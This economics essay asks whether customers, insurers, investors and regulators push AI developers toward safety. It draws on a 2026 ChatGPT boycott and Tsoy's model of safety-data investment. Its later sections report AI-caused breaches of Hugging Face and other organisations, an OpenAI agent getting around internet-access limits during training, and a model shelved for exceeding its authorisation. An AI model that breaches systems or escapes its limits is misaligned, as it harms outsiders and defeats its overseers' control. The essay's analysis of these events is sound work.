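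The best measurements come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks mobile apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) published Sensor Tower's figures for the first few days. Futurism and The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* later reported those for March and April.

| ChatGPT app | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% on the previous day | Lee |
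| US uninstalls per day, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days | Lee |
| US daily users, 1 March | Down 2% on 23 February | Lee |
| Uninstalls, March | Up 413% on a year earlier | Futurism |
| Uninstalls, April | Up 132% on a year earlier | Futurism |
| Monthly users, April | Up 78%, presumably on a year earlier | The Verge |

The rise in uninstalls overstates how much more likely people were to delete ChatGPT, because it had far more users than a year before. If it had 1.78 times as many users in April and 2.32 times as many uninstalls, the average user was about 30 percent more likely to delete it. The same calculation for March, when its user numbers were probably growing faster, suggests that people were two to three times as likely to delete it. The surge was large but had mostly faded by April.

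The number of people using the app barely changed. Lee also found that ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13 percent between Friday and Saturday, but some of that drop may be normal for a weekend. The comparison with 23 February compares a Sunday with a Monday, so even the 2 percent may not be entirely due to the boycott.

Claude's gains were more visible. It rose from 124th in Apple's US app rankings on 28 January to first on 28 February, and on 2 March, for the first time, more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

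Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* reported that nobody had verified the campaign's February count of pledges. By early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million people, about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, but that count included some who had only shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of its reported revenue that August. Under the condition for honest trade, with interest at 5 percent, a seller that permanently loses 1.5 percent of its customers loses less than four months' profit.

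OpenAI responded anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The bad publicity, and perhaps his own staff's objections, probably worried him more than the lost subscriptions.

The campaign was still going in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as a protest against OpenAI's power and influence. That month, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that users were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. Google had no part in the Pentagon dispute, so ordinary competition is the likelier cause of most of the decline in ChatGPT's share. ChatGPT's user base kept growing even as its share fell.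 *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) described wider use across age groups and countries in the first quarter, and *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (TechSpot) reported that milestone in June.

The boycott shows that users will leave over a developer's conduct when they can see a competitor that behaved differently. It is weaker evidence that users would leave over a safety failure, because the boycotters were protesting against politics and a military contract, and nothing had gone wrong with ChatGPT.

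### How clients' own rivalry can pay for safety

A business may also pay for a safer model without threatening to switch providers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that lead to fines or a worse reputation.

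The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect, *n*. It then bargains with each client over a fee. Each client adds some safety data of its own, *k*, and finally decides how much to sell. Its cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the extra cost of imperfect training. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's general data is for the client's task. The exponent *β* sets how quickly mistakes become rarer as data accumulates.

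A client adds data until the next piece would cost more than it saves. Let *λ* be the price of a piece of data, and *A* the rate at which the client's profit rises as its unit cost falls. The client then aims for

*k* + *n*^*ρ* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

The right side does not depend on *n*. So if the provider collects more data, the client collects less and the total stays the same, unless the provider's data alone already exceeds that total.

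Competition between clients works through *A*. When one travel agency's costs fall, it takes some sales from the others, which is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. With five clients whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each client's private gain from lower costs is 2.3 times the industry's gain. If *β* is 1, each client then aims for about 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

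That may still be too little. In the same example, the clients aim for about 3 percent less than would be best for the companies and their consumers together, and Tsoy's main measure of consumer welfare leaves out the harm consumers suffer from accidents. More competitors can also reduce each client's spending, because a firm with smaller sales gains less from avoiding mistakes.

The provider has a weaker incentive. In the main model it pays nothing when a client's chatbot makes a mistake, and benefits from safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model. With a flat subscription fee, bargaining gives it a share *φ* of that extra value. If there are *m* clients, all still adding data of their own, and each piece of data costs the provider *λ_p*, it collects

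*n* = (*φmρλ*/*λ_p*)^(1/(1−*ρ*))

Setting *φ* to 1 in the same expression gives the amount that maximizes the industry's profit. If the provider keeps half the benefit and *ρ* is also a half, it collects only a quarter of that amount. The clients make up the shortfall, but at a higher total cost, because each must collect separately what the provider could have collected once for everyone. If the provider collects so much that the clients add nothing, rivalry among the clients pushes the provider's spending up, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

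A provider with more bargaining power keeps more of the benefit. If *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the provider's safety spending rises from 25 to 64 percent of the best amount. Tsoy finds that greater bargaining power never reduces the provider's safety spending, which is evidence against the claim that concentrated AI markets must be less safe.

Bargaining power is not quite the same as concentration, though. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, where a client can threaten to use a rival's model. The threat lowers the fee but leaves safety spending unchanged, because it reduces the provider's income by the same amount however much safety data the provider collects. If clients moved to an open-weight model, safety would generally fall, because no provider would be collecting data for everyone.

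This result depends on clients being able to judge how safe a model is when they bargain over the fee. Clients also bargain only once, so unlike customers in Klein and Leffler's model, they cannot punish a provider later for what it did earlier. Tsoy also assumes that the clients are alike and that none of them can use AI to drive the others out of business.

Most importantly, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Clients can learn from experience how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but not how likely a model is to cause a disaster that has never happened.

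### Harm to people outside the sale

In Tsoy's main model, an accident matters to the companies only if it costs a client money. The breach of Hugging Face may have cost OpenAI's clients nothing. Customers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to people outside the transaction, which economists call an externality.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which its customers would suffer $5 million. The precaution is worthwhile, but customers who cared only about themselves would pay at most $5 million for it, so the developer would lose money by taking it. Better information or easier switching between developers would not solve this problem.

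Airlines are more exposed to their supplier's failures than AI customers are. When a MAX crashes, the airline loses an aircraft, its passengers and its crew, and it may lose future bookings. If AI breaches mostly hurt outsiders, AI customers will probably put less pressure on their suppliers than airlines put on Boeing, even though they can switch suppliers more easily. This is an inference from the two cases, not a finding from a study of either market.

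Hugging Face could still complain, but it lacked the influence that the airline chiefs had over Boeing as major customers. Delangue could appeal to public opinion, and he could have gone to court.

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm. But Tsoy shows that if a law only shifts some existing liability from clients to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match and safety spending stays the same. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the added cost mainly shrinks the developer's business, and safety spending may shrink too.

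### When every developer has the same fault

An OpenAI customer alarmed by the Hugging Face breach could have moved to Anthropic, then learned on 30 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. Meta and Google had also disclosed breaches.

Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. If all sellers have the same fault, dissatisfied customers keep switching between them. Each seller gains its rivals' unhappy customers as it loses its own, so none suffers the fall in sales that would prompt it to improve. Hirschman thought competition could even benefit these sellers, because customers who are busy looking for an alternative do not organise to complain.

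When customers switch between developers over safety, the signal is weak because the moves partly cancel out. Suppose one developer has 60 customers and another has 40, and a tenth of each group switches to the other over safety. The larger developer loses six customers and gains four. Ten customers have switched, but the larger developer sees a net loss of only two, and the smaller one seems to be doing well because it has gained two.

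Ordinary turnover would make even that loss hard to notice. About 4 percent of Ramp's customers already leave each developer in a typical month. If another 1 percent left each developer for a rival over safety, nobody could detect it from monthly revenue.

The boycott sent a clearer signal because OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly made opposite choices. After the breaches, customers had no such contrast. They could have compared how serious the breaches were and how each company responded, but few businesses have the expertise to do that. Punishing every disclosure would also give developers a reason to hide their next breach.

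A failure at one company may also damage the others. *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026) argues that most people see AI as a single category and blame all of it when one model fails. It reports that only about 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops. That figure shows widespread distrust, but it doesn't show that one company's failures caused distrust of another.

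If Trent is right, each developer bears only part of the damage it does to public trust. If four developers share the damage equally, a careless one bears a quarter of it and its rivals bear the rest. Careful developers then have a good reason to want common standards, because they cannot protect their reputations on their own.

### Whether others supply the pressure that customers do not

Insurance could give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders, because insurers want to avoid paying for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when this makes an industry safer. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may become less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this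 effect.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, since market discipline is weakest for those accidents. Companies cannot pay for damage greater than everything they own, a problem insurance could reduce. Suppose a developer could halve a yearly risk of 0.2 percent of causing $1 trillion of damage. This would prevent $1 billion of expected damage a year. But if the most the developer could lose was $131 billion, the amount Anthropic had in hand, the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $131 million a year, and it would have no financial reason to spend more than that.

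Trout does not expect suitable insurance to appear without government action. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers would then pay for one another's accidents, so they would want to monitor each other. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. The scheme would not fully solve the problem of limited assets, since an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy.

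Insurers may be moving away from covering AI. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions, clauses that let an insurer refuse to pay for losses that AI causes. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it, but a business that has to bear its own AI losses may choose its model more carefully.

The breaches do not seem to have deterred investors. In September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI had not yet raised the money, and it might have sought a higher valuation without the breaches. But if it expects investors to value it at over 50% more than in March, it has little reason to fear that they will punish it for the breaches.

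Employees can put pressure on a developer because skilled researchers are hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival. NDTV reported in September that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. One resignation is unlikely to change a company's plans, but it might change them if a large group of researchers threatened to leave.

Regulators can influence safety most directly. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement reduces what companies spend on safety only if it is so strict that the provider leaves the market or clients give up AI. On 30 September, a US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A day earlier, several of the companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors.

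### Why the developers paused

Several developers slowed their own work after the breaches. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI said in August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced the same month that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

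The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got around limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

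These accounts attribute the decisions to breaches and test results, and none mentions pressure from customers. Customers may still have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an agent access to its files and email would be harmed directly if the agent exceeded its limits, so OpenAI could have lost a lot of business by releasing the model. In that case, the interests of customers and outsiders largely coincide.

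Fear of losing customers is a less convincing explanation for the training pauses. Customers do not see how a developer trains its next model, and a breach during training usually hurts someone other than them. OpenAI and Anthropic had other reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits, new laws or a worse accident. Their managers may also have been alarmed by what their models had done.

Customers may even make pausing harder, because they move quickly to better models. The median lead between developers lasts only about seven weeks, so a two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for developers to coordinate how fast they advance and to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to match Anthropic's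 commitment to admit evaluators. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI.
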